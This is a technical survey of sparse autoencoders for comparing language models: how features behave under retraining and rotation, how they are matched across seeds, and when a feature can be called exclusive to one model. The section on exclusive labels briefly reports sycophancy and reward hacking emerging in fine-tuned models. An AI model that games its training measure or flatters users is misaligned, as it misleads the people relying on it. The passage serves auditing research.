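# Comparing AI models with sparse dictionaries: how features change under retraining and rotation, and when a feature is exclusive to one model

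## Sparse dictionaries and the claims made from them

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers that contain its intermediate results. A sparse dictionary rebuilds each list from a few parts drawn from a large stock, in the hope that a person can recognise what each part represents. Since 2023, researchers have used these dictionaries to find concepts inside language models, change how the models behave, and compare one model with another. Comparison depends most on the dictionary being reliable, because a part found in only one model may be a product of the dictionary rather than a difference between the models.

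### Activations, directions and superposition

Each layer of a network computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or part of a word) or image patch. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is still a standard test subject, the activation passed from layer to layer has 768 numbers, so each token is represented by a point in 768-dimensional space.

Single coordinates of this space seldom mean much, so researchers look at directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept that a person can name, such as refusal or French text, corresponds roughly to one direction in activation space. How far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more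 of the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There are counterexamples, including concepts that occupy several interacting dimensions, and the survey treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model of written language presumably has to track far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap can stay small even with many concepts, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. It still causes interference, which means that when one concept is active, every concept with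 an overlapping direction looks slightly active too.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case, in which two on/off concepts are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means that concept 1 is on, and a negative h means that concept 2 is on. The scheme fails only when both are on and cancel to zero. If each is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², and the share of each concept's variance that can be read back is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99 per cent at p = 0.01. A linear readout recovers at most 50 per cent, so recovering more takes a nonlinear step, here the cut at zero.

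Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training produces such arrangements on its own. They trained a small network to represent five concepts of differing importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90 per cent it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons also arise in networks with more dimensions than they need.

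### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large set, one can try to recover the set from the activations alone. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on activations they have collected from one layer of the model under study. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it consists of two lines:

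z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder (upper line) computes a score for each dictionary entry by multiplying the activation h with that entry's row of W_enc and adding a bias. The function σ then applies the sparsity rule, which sets most scores, including all negative ones, to zero. The result is z, the list of activation strengths. The decoder (lower line) multiplies each strength by a direction, then sums the results and a constant vector b_dec to produce ĥ, an approximate copy of h.

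A feature is one unit of this dictionary. It has a strength z_i, which changes from token to token, and a decoder direction e_i (one column of W_dec), which stays fixed after training. Training produces features, but showing that a feature tracks a concept requires further evidence. In the main experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, the dictionary has 16,384 features for an activation of 768 numbers. On any one token, 64 features are active, or about 0.4 per cent.

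Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to lower the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α L_reg(z),

where the squared distance measures how badly the copy fails and the optional second term penalises strengths that are not sparse enough. Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. Any understandable feature is a by-product of rebuilding activations from few parts.

Three sparsity rules recur in the experiments on comparing dictionaries. The L1 rule cuts negative scores to zero and sets the penalty L_reg to the sum of all the strengths. A direct count of active features would be the more natural penalty, but it is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it. Training could reduce the sum without making anything sparser by halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction, so researchers hold the decoder directions at length 1. The penalty also lowers the strengths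 of features that should be active, which makes the copy worse, and this side effect is harder to remove.

TopK drops the penalty and keeps the k largest scores for each token. This sets the sparsity exactly, but a full stop gets as many features as a technical term. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced a method that keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n tokens, so k becomes the average number of features per token. In the paper's experiments, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. A token's features should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, so after training the method switches to a fixed threshold. This threshold is the smallest score kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

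A small example shows the differences. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has four features, which point right (1, 0), up (0, 1), left (−1, 0) and down (0, −1), in opposite pairs as in the toy models. Each encoder row equals the corresponding decoder direction, and b_dec is zero. Token A has the activation (3, 2) and token B has (0.5, 0). Before any rule applies, the right, up, left and down features score 3, 2, −3 and −2 on token A, and 0.5, 0, −0.5 and 0 on token B. For the L1 rule with a penalty weight of 1, an encoder bias of −0.5 for every feature minimises the loss. For the other rules, the bias is zero.

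| Rule | Token A, active features | Copy of A | Token B, active features | Copy of B | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, α = 1 | right 2.5, up 1.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | none | (0, 0) | 0.75 |
| TopK, k = 1 | right 3 | (3, 0) | right 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 4 |
| BatchTopK, k = 1 | right 3, up 2 | (3, 2) | none | (0, 0) | 0.25 |

L1 finds the right features for token A but shrinks them. TopK has to spend one feature on each token and loses the whole upward part of A. BatchTopK gives both features to the token that needs them. (The two tokens flatter BatchTopK, of course.)

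### Scoring a dictionary and comparing two

Squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so papers usually report explained variance:

EV = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation and E the average over tokens. A perfect copy scores 1. Predicting the mean every time scores 0, and a copy worse than the mean gets a negative score. In the hand-worked example the L1 rule scores 0.85, TopK 0.22 and BatchTopK 0.95. The gaps on real activations are much smaller. On one middle layer of GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues measured 0.892 for both TopK and BatchTopK with 64 active features, and 0.833 for an L1 dictionary with about 62.

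Researchers compare individual features by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Decoder directions have length 1, so their cosine similarity is just their dot product. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.5 is far beyond chance, though the directions are still 60 degrees apart.

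A number called the seed fixes the random starting weights of a training run and any other random choices in it. The SAE loss has many local minima, so runs with different starting weights can produce different dictionaries that reconstruct the activations about equally well. Studies differ in what the seed controls. Gerasimov and colleagues fed every run the same tokens in the same order, so their runs differ only in starting weights. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed also selected the text samples, so any disagreement between runs combines the effects of different starting weights and different data.

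The numbering of features is arbitrary, so the features of two runs must be matched before they can be compared. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, illustrate this with a shuffled SAE. Randomly reordering the rows of a trained dictionary's encoder, and the columns of its decoder to match, leaves its features and its reconstruction of every activation unchanged. Yet comparing the original and shuffled dictionaries by feature number would make them look unrelated. Matching means finding each feature's most similar counterpart in the other dictionary. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

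### Rebuilding, describing, using

People who work with sparse dictionaries easily shift between three claims that each need separate evidence: that the dictionary reconstructs the activations, that a feature has an understandable description, and that the feature is a unit the model uses.

High explained variance supports only the claim that a dictionary rebuilds the model's activations accurately. If the four directions in the hand-worked example are rotated by 45 degrees and two features can be active per token, the rotated dictionary rebuilds every point of the plane exactly, as the original does, so reconstruction accuracy gives no reason to prefer either one. A stricter check puts the copy ĥ back into the model and measures how much worse its next-word predictions become, but both dictionaries would pass that too.

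Another language model usually writes a feature's description by reading the passages where the feature is most active and summarizing what they share. A detection score between 0 and 1 measures how well the description separates new passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. Paulo and Belrose found an average score of 0.72 across a dictionary of about 32,000 features. Two controls count against treating a high score as a sign that the feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, and many of the features still got high detection scores. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points came close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

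To get evidence that a model uses a feature, researchers have to intervene on it. They remove the feature to see whether the behaviour goes away, add it to see whether the behaviour appears, and check whether unrelated behaviour stays the same. There is some evidence of this kind for refusal, obtained without a dictionary. Researchers subtracted the average activation on requests that a model complies with from the average on requests that it refuses, and shifting activations along the resulting direction strongly changed how often the model refused. Few dictionary features have been tested as thoroughly. Paulo and Belrose found that two runs on a Llama 3 model shared only 30 per cent of their features. They suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activation space, which is a much weaker claim than that it lists the model's own units.

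### Exclusive labels

Developers usually make a finished model by fine-tuning a general base model, which means training it further on narrower data or on feedback. Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviours arise at this stage, such as sycophancy and reward hacking (scoring well on the training measure without doing the task). Comparing the model's internals before and after fine-tuning might reveal problems that behavioural tests miss because nobody thought to test for them. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers intervened on features that were more active after fine-tuning and found some that were responsible for misaligned behaviour. Checking a rival developer's model is a similar problem, but whoever has to approve it may know neither its training data nor its developer's aims.

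The most attractive result of such a comparison is an exclusive label, the claim that a feature belongs to only one of the two models. Researchers obtain these labels from separate dictionaries or from a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models at once. An auditor can review a few dozen exclusive features in an afternoon, while the full dictionary has tens of thousands.

Calling a feature exclusive to one model claims that this model has it and the other lacks it, and the second claim is much harder to support. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for confessing previous faults that appears in a fine-tuned model's dictionary but not in the original's. The fine-tuned model may not use this feature, and the original may contain a representation that could steer it into confessing but that its dictionary failed to pick out. They advise treating exclusive features as hypotheses.

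Testing such a hypothesis requires answering three questions. The first is whether the feature returns when someone retrains the dictionary with another seed. If most dictionaries trained on its own model lack the feature, its absence from the other model's dictionary is no evidence of a difference. The second is whether the feature survives a change of coordinates. Rotating all the activations at a layer and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow changes every decoder direction but leaves the model's outputs the same, and there is no reason to expect separately trained models to share coordinates. The third is whether the feature is absent from the other model or only from the dictionary trained on it.

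## Measuring how much of a dictionary returns after retraining

Checking whether a feature returns after retraining requires only one model. A researcher trains the dictionary several times with different seeds, pairs up features across runs, chooses a match threshold and reports the share of features that pass it. Published shares range from 30 to more than 90 per cent, and much of that variation comes from the choices researchers make in this procedure.

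### Runs that differ only in the seed

Everything except the seed has to stay the same: the model, the layer, the dictionary size, the sparsity rule, and preferably the training tokens and their order. Paulo and Belrose kept all of these fixed in their main experiment. They trained TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the first 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training text.

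Ready-made dictionaries can break this design unnoticed if they share a random seed. Balagansky and colleagues had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models with good results, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every dictionary in the collection started from the same seed, and they think the good results probably depend on that. Dictionaries with the same starting weights are more likely to learn similar features, so anyone comparing two downloaded dictionaries should check their seeds first.

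### Matching the features

The matching method that takes the least compute is to compare each feature's decoder direction in dictionary A with every decoder direction in dictionary B and keep the highest cosine similarity. Several features of A may then be matched to the same feature of B. One-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm prevents this by using each feature of B at most once.

Suppose dictionaries A and B each have three features. The cosine similarities are 0.92 for A1 and B1, 0.80 for A2 and B1, 0.60 for A2 and B2, and 0.65 for A3 and B3, and all others are near 0. A1 and A2 both have B1 as their best match, and A3 has B3. The one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity is A1–B1, A2–B2 and A3–B3, which pairs A2 with B2 even though A2 is more similar to B1. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) also uses a stricter rule, exclusive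 matching, which counts a pair only if neither feature has any other partner above the threshold.

| Matching rule | Features that return at threshold 0.7 | At threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best match, starting from A | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Best match, starting from B | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One-to-one | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Exclusive matching | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

A2 complicates the count. A1 and A2 both lie close to B1, so they are at most 60 degrees apart, and dictionary B has one direction where dictionary A has two similar ones. Best-match counting counts A2 as returned when it starts from A, and gives a different total when it starts from B. Exclusive matching leaves out both A1 and A2 because they both match B1. It would count A1 again at a threshold of 0.85, so a stricter threshold can raise the count under this rule.

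On real dictionaries, the choice between best-match and one-to-one matching matters much less. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, and 97.8 per cent of the features that matched under either rule matched under both. They use best-match, which takes far less computation for many runs. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm on principle, but found that the share of matched features hardly changed without it.

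Each feature has an encoder row as well as a decoder direction. The two start training pointing the same way but can diverge. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. They count a feature as shared only if both pairings give it the same counterpart and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. This rule can't count more features as shared than one-to-one matching on decoder directions alone. In their Pythia experiment, the average similarity was 0.72 where the two pairings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed.

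Researchers can also ignore the weights and compare what the features do. They run both dictionaries on the same N inputs and compute the Pearson correlation between the strengths a_n of one feature and b_n of the other:

r = Σ (a_n − ā)(b_n − b̄) / √( Σ (a_n − ā)² · Σ (b_n − b̄)² ),

where ā and b̄ are the average strengths. A high r means that the two features are active on the same inputs, whatever their directions, so the measure still works when two models use different coordinates. It depends on the choice of inputs, and it can disagree with cosine similarity. If two rare features have identical decoder directions, but one is active on only a third of the inputs that activate the other (at equal strength), their cosine similarity is 1 and their correlation is about 0.58.

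Peng and colleagues applied both measures to dictionaries trained on text embeddings, each a single vector representing a whole text. They started from a dictionary with 4,096 features and looked for matches in all the larger dictionaries they had trained, up to 131,072 features. On embeddings from Google's Gemini model, 72.6 per cent of the features had a match in every larger dictionary by direction and 59.7 per cent by correlation. On embeddings from Nvidia's Nemotron model, the figures were 69.4 and 66.4 per cent. The correlation figures may be somewhat low because the search covered only a shortlist of candidates for each feature, as computing every pair over 90 million texts is impractical.

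### Chance levels and the threshold

A match threshold should lie well above what unrelated directions reach by luck. The cosine similarity between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions behaves roughly like a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.036 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But a search for the best match takes the largest of F such values, where F is the number of features in the other dictionary, and the largest of F normal draws lies about √(2 ln F) standard deviations above the mean. The best cosine similarity to expect by chance is therefore about

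√(2 ln F / d).

This gives a chance level of 0.16 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 0.08 for 131,072 features in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B. Widening the dictionary barely changes the chance level, because it depends on F only through its logarithm. With eight times as many features in 768 dimensions, it rises from 0.16 to 0.18.

The formula assumes that directions spread evenly over the whole space. If 16,384 random directions lay within the same 50 dimensions, the best match would reach about 0.5 by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this assumption with a control on real activations. When they trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that returned in nearly every run collapsed across a wide range of thresholds, while dictionaries trained on the real GPT-2 kept a large share. So the training procedure and a crowded space do not fully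 explain the matches on the real model.

Most of these studies use a threshold of 0.7. That is far above chance, but it is a loose standard of sameness, because two directions that meet it can be 46 degrees apart, with each accounting for only 49 per cent of the other's squared length. Paulo and Belrose have an empirical reason for using it. In their Pythia experiment, the similarities of matched pairs formed a high cluster and a low cluster, so a threshold between the two is not very arbitrary.

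Paulo and Belrose also compared descriptions of matched features. In one pair, with a similarity of 0.75, both features responded to percentage signs. In another, with a similarity of 0.44, one feature's description was about abbreviations in legal citations, while the other's was just "Punctuation marks". These examples make the 0.7 threshold look better than it should, because for pairs below it they deliberately picked cases in which one feature had a good description and the other a poor one.

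The two clusters do not appear in every comparison. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used the joint encoder and decoder rule to compare dictionaries trained on 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK dictionary on the language model Qwen3-8B, 73 per cent of features matched at a threshold of 0.3, 49 per cent at 0.5 and 18 per cent at 0.7. Nearly a third of the features lie between 0.5 and 0.7, so a small change in the threshold would substantially change the percentage reported. Rankings are less sensitive to the threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues varied it for several sparsity rules and found that their order of stability stayed the same.

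### The reappearance rate

Comparing two runs gives only a yes or no for each feature. With more runs one can estimate how often a particular feature returns. Gerasimov and colleagues choose one dictionary as the anchor, train N others, and compute for each anchor feature i the reappearance rate

p̂_i = (1/N) Σ_k 1[ max_j cos(e_i, e_j⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ θ ].

Here e_i is the feature's decoder direction, e_j⁽ᵏ⁾ is the direction of feature j in retrained dictionary k, and θ is the match threshold. The bracket equals 1 if dictionary k contains at least one match and 0 otherwise. A feature with matches in 19 of 20 retrained dictionaries has a rate of 0.95.

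The seeds are independent, so the number of matches across N seeds follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true rate. When a feature has no matches, this formula gives an estimated error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. A 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the true rate is then more useful. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/N), the rate at which there would be a 5 per cent chance of finding no matches.

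| Retrained dictionaries (N) | Standard error if the true rate is 0.75 | Highest plausible rate if no match turns up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 95 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A single retraining can give a good estimate of how much of the whole dictionary returns, because it averages over thousands of features, but it provides almost no information about any one feature. Five retrainings are enough to identify the least repeatable features, but not to confirm that a feature returns reliably. A feature with a true return rate of 0.7 has a 17 per cent chance of returning all five times, so about 1,700 out of 10,000 such features would look perfectly repeatable. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its return rate is 0.95 or more and unstable if it is 0.05 or less. With their 95 retrainings, a stable feature has at least 91 matches and an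 unstable one has at most 4.

The average of the rates over all features is the share of the dictionary expected to return in one further run, and it can be compared with the overlap that other researchers measure between two runs. It does not show how the rates are distributed. For example, the average is the same whether half the features always return and half never do, or every feature returns half the time. A researcher can discard the unreliable half and trust the rest only in the first case.

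### What repeated training found

Real dictionaries look more like the first case. In the Pythia experiment, Paulo and Belrose found that two runs shared 42 per cent of their features. They then trained seven more dictionaries and measured the share of one run's features that had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of a match in each run, only about 1 per cent would remain unmatched, but about 35 per cent did. The unmatched share fell slowly as runs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This suggests that some features would stay unmatched however many dictionaries one trained, though the evidence covers only nine runs.

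Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token, and measured how often features reappeared. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. About 52 per cent of the features were stable and 10 per cent unstable. They describe relatively few features as falling between these groups, but by their own cut-offs 38 per cent do, so a researcher who picks a feature at random has a fair chance of getting one that returns in only some runs.

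The lowest well-known figure for features shared between seeds, 30 per cent, comes from the largest dictionary that Paulo and Belrose trained, with 131,072 features on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B. Two earlier studies, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found more than 90 per cent of features shared on GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and the L1 rule instead of TopK. When Paulo and Belrose trained L1 dictionaries on GPT-2, these also overlapped more than TopK ones. They suggest that TopK makes training less predictable because a feature switches on or off abruptly as it enters or leaves the top k.

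The GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues put numbers on the difference, all for dictionaries of the same width on the same layer:

| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
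| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

At about the same number of active features, L1 dictionaries are much more repeatable than TopK dictionaries but reconstruct worse. Their lower accuracy explains only part of the difference in stability, since an L1 dictionary with 91 active features has 14 percentage points more stable features than a TopK dictionary with 32, even though their explained variance is nearly the same. With either rule, allowing more active features improves the reconstruction and lowers the share of features that returns. Paulo and Belrose saw the same effect of k, the number of active features in TopK, on Pythia.

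### Wider dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries get wider, and concluded that sparse autoencoders seem to diverge as they grow. Peng and colleagues measured this fall on Gemini text embeddings, which have 3,072 dimensions. At each of three widths, they trained a second TopK dictionary with a different seed and matched as many features as possible one-to-one between the two dictionaries, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each pair.

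| Features in the dictionary | Active features per text | Matched features | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share of features that are matched falls, while the number of matched features rises 38-fold. The widest dictionary has 28,672 more features than the middle one, and the matched count grows by about half that number. Whether this amounts to divergence depends on what the user wants. The wide dictionary is worse for someone who picks a feature at random, but better for someone who wants as many repeatable features as possible and is willing to retrain to identify them.

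Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory in which activations are sums of a fixed set of underlying features. They prove that under certain conditions, including the right choice of sparsity, a dictionary too small to hold all the features recovers the most common ones, and a larger dictionary also recovers less common ones. The common features should then remain when the dictionary's width changes. Consistent with this, 72.6 per cent of the features in their 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, and 72.7 per cent did when they repeated the test with another seed. The prediction held on two embedding models. They leave testing it on the layer-by-layer activations inside a language model to future work.

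The widest dictionary in the table also has twice as many active features per text (k), and a larger k lowers repeatability in both the GPT-2 and the Pythia experiments. Every dictionary was trained on about 2 billion sampled embeddings, so each feature of a wide dictionary had fewer examples to learn from. Dividing total activations by the number of features gives an average of about 128 million activations per feature during training in the smallest dictionary, 16 million in the middle one and 4 million in the widest. Some of the fall to 54.5 per cent could therefore come from a shortage of data, but the causes cannot be separated with only one extra seed per width.

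### More training data

A shortage of training data explains only part of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 dictionaries on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 per cent, only slightly below the 10 per cent they had measured at 1 billion tokens. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but increasingly slowly.

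Ghosh and colleagues studied the lower end of this range, where researchers short of computing power are likely to work. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, then used the joint rule with a threshold of 0.7 to match each one to a reference trained on 500 million. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK dictionary shared 2.2 per cent of its features with the reference after 5 million tokens, 16.9 per cent after 25 million and 28.9 per cent after 50 million. For L1 dictionaries the figures were 28.4, 41.1 and 47.3 per cent.

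A dictionary can reconstruct well while having almost none of the reference's features. The researchers scored how well the model still predicted the next word from each dictionary's reconstructions, on a scale where 1 means no loss. Even the BatchTopK dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens came within 0.007 of the reference's score on average. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor signal for when to stop training if the goal is to recover the reference's features.

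The runs in this experiment seem to have shared a seed, so the percentages probably don't measure how much of a dictionary returns after retraining with a new seed. Two of the three matched pairs that the paper prints as examples have the same feature number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from independent random weights. Shared starting weights would also help to explain why the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same counterpart for 67 per cent of the BatchTopK features after only 5 million tokens, when the average decoder similarity was just 0.45.

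Without a second 500-million-token run using another seed, it is hard to say how far 28.9 per cent falls short of the agreement that is possible. It is also unclear whether the experiment isolates the effect of data. According to the paper, the number of training steps stayed fixed and each activation was used once, but with batches of 2,048 activations, both cannot be true across a hundredfold range of data. If the smaller budgets also meant fewer steps, the improvement may come partly from longer training.

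Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of it learns the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that every optimal dictionary contains the same features and that training finds an optimum. The second assumption may well fail because the loss has many local minima, and in that case more data alone might not make two runs learn the same features.

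How many features return depends on the content of the training data as well as the amount. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,384 features on five different mixtures of text, some of which had no datasets in common, and found that pairs of dictionaries shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. So if two models are compared using dictionaries trained on different text collections, many features will lack a counterpart even if the models don't differ.

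### Why the headline numbers do not line up

The best-known results all use TopK dictionaries and a threshold of 0.7, which makes them look more comparable than they are.

| Source | Activations | Features | Features per dimension | Matching rule | Share that returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward output | 131,072 | 32 | one-to-one, encoder and decoder | 30% |
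| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, feedforward output | 32,768 | 43 | one-to-one, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | 21 | best match, decoder only | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | 11 | one-to-one, decoder only | 54.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 512 | 0.2 | one-to-one, decoder only | 91.8% |

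The table cannot establish whether larger models have less repeatable dictionaries, because Llama's dictionary is also eight times as wide as GPT-2's and was matched under the joint rule, which is stricter than matching on decoder directions alone. Both differences lower Llama's figure, and no experiment has changed one of them at a time between these two settings. Overlap can also depend on where in the network the dictionary is trained. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for dictionaries trained on feedforward outputs than for those trained on the activations passed from layer to layer, but this was not true on Pythia.

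The 91.8 per cent score needs the most caution, because it is a poor guide to the dictionaries that people use to look for differences between models. It comes from a dictionary with 512 features for 3,072 dimensions, which has room to make all its directions perpendicular. That dictionary never has to separate more concepts than there are dimensions, which is the purpose of sparse dictionaries.

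Song and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that consistency between runs can be high and that it should become a standard measure. Their recommendation is hard to dispute, because reconstruction accuracy reveals so little about consistency. Consistency is high for L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 and narrow dictionaries on text embeddings, but not for the wide TopK dictionary on Llama.

A standard measure would also have to specify whether to report an average similarity or the share of features above a threshold. Only the average gives partial credit for near misses. The BatchTopK dictionary that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens scores 0.45 by average decoder similarity and 2.2 per cent by their joint rule, and either could fairly be reported as the main result.

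Labelling a feature exclusive to one model requires knowing how often that particular feature returns, which these averages don't show. A feature may return every time even if its dictionary's average overlap is 30 per cent, or never return even if the average is 75 per cent. The relevant rate is the one measured over dictionaries with the same width, sparsity rule and training text as the one that produced the label. Twenty retrainings would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.1.

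## Why some features return and others do not

A low reappearance rate can have different causes. Training may have stopped too early or settled in a poor local minimum, in which case a better run would find the feature. Many dictionaries may also describe the activations equally well, and then longer training will not make the runs agree.

### When sparse codes and dictionaries are unique

A sparse code is the list of strengths that rebuilds an activation from a given dictionary. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k active features, rebuild the same activation exactly. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. This cannot happen if every set of 2k directions in the dictionary is linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The dictionary's spark is the size of its smallest dependent set, so whenever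 k is less than half the spark, at most one code with k or fewer active features can rebuild a given activation exactly.

In d dimensions the spark is at most d + 1. For GPT-2 that is 769, which would allow up to 384 active features, but nobody can check every set of directions in a large dictionary. A cheaper test uses the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. The code is unique if

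k < ½ (1 + 1/μ).

This guarantee applies only when few features are active. Among any 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.035, so the test can never cover more than 14 active features, and the GPT-2 dictionaries mostly use 64. If even one pair of features has a similarity of 0.5, the test covers only one active feature. Codes may still be unique when the test fails, but the guarantee also assumes exact reconstruction. A dictionary that leaves 11 per cent of the variance unexplained will usually have many codes that fit about equally well.

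Even when each activation has a unique code, the dictionary may not be unique. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a simplified autoencoder has the true features as its only optimum under three conditions. First, the chance that any given feature is active must approach zero, so hardly any token has more than one active feature. Second, the autoencoder must have exactly as many features as there are true ones. Third, all true directions must be at least 90 degrees apart, which is possible for at most 2d directions in d dimensions, or 1,536 in GPT-2. Trained dictionaries are far from meeting these conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to expect two training runs to find the same features.

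### Rotating features among themselves

Without a sparsity rule, individual features would not be determined at all. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, show this with a linear autoencoder whose k decoder directions are perpendicular and form the columns of a matrix W. The strengths are z = Wᵀh and the reconstruction is WWᵀh. Now replace W with WQ, where Q is any k × k rotation. The reconstruction becomes

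(WQ)(WQ)ᵀh = WQQᵀWᵀh = WWᵀh,

which is the same as before, for every activation. The strengths change to Qᵀz. Here Q mixes the features with one another and leaves the model's activations alone.

A linear classifier that uses all the feature strengths works equally well before and after the rotation. One that uses only the best few may do worse afterward, because Q can spread information from one feature over many. Gupte and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they repeatedly trained Pythia 160M on its own output. Fine-tuning the original SAE on each new version of the model largely restored reconstruction quality and the performance of classifiers that used every feature, but classifiers limited to the top few features still performed worse than in a control model trained on real text.

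Sparsity removes some of the freedom to rotate features. Suppose activations lie only along two perpendicular axes, so that (3, 0) and (0, 2) occur but (3, 2) does not. If the features lie along the axes, each token needs only one active feature. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, (3, 0) needs two, with strengths of 2.12 and −2.12. This raises the sum of absolute strengths from 3 to 4.24 and breaks the rule that strengths cannot be negative. The axes are therefore the better choice. But if the activations fill the plane evenly, no rotation is sparser than another.

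Two dictionaries with non-negative features can rebuild the same activations exactly even if their features point in different directions. For example, dictionary A might have three features in a plane, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, while dictionary B has three in the same plane at 60°, 180° and 300°. Every activation in the plane lies along one of A's directions or between two neighbouring ones, so A rebuilds it exactly with at most two active features. The same is true of B.

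| Activation | Code in A | Code in B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0°: 1 | 60°: 1, 300°: 1 |
| (2.5, 0.87) | 0°: 3, 120°: 1 | 60°: 3, 300°: 2 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 0°: 1, 120°: 1 | 60°: 1 |

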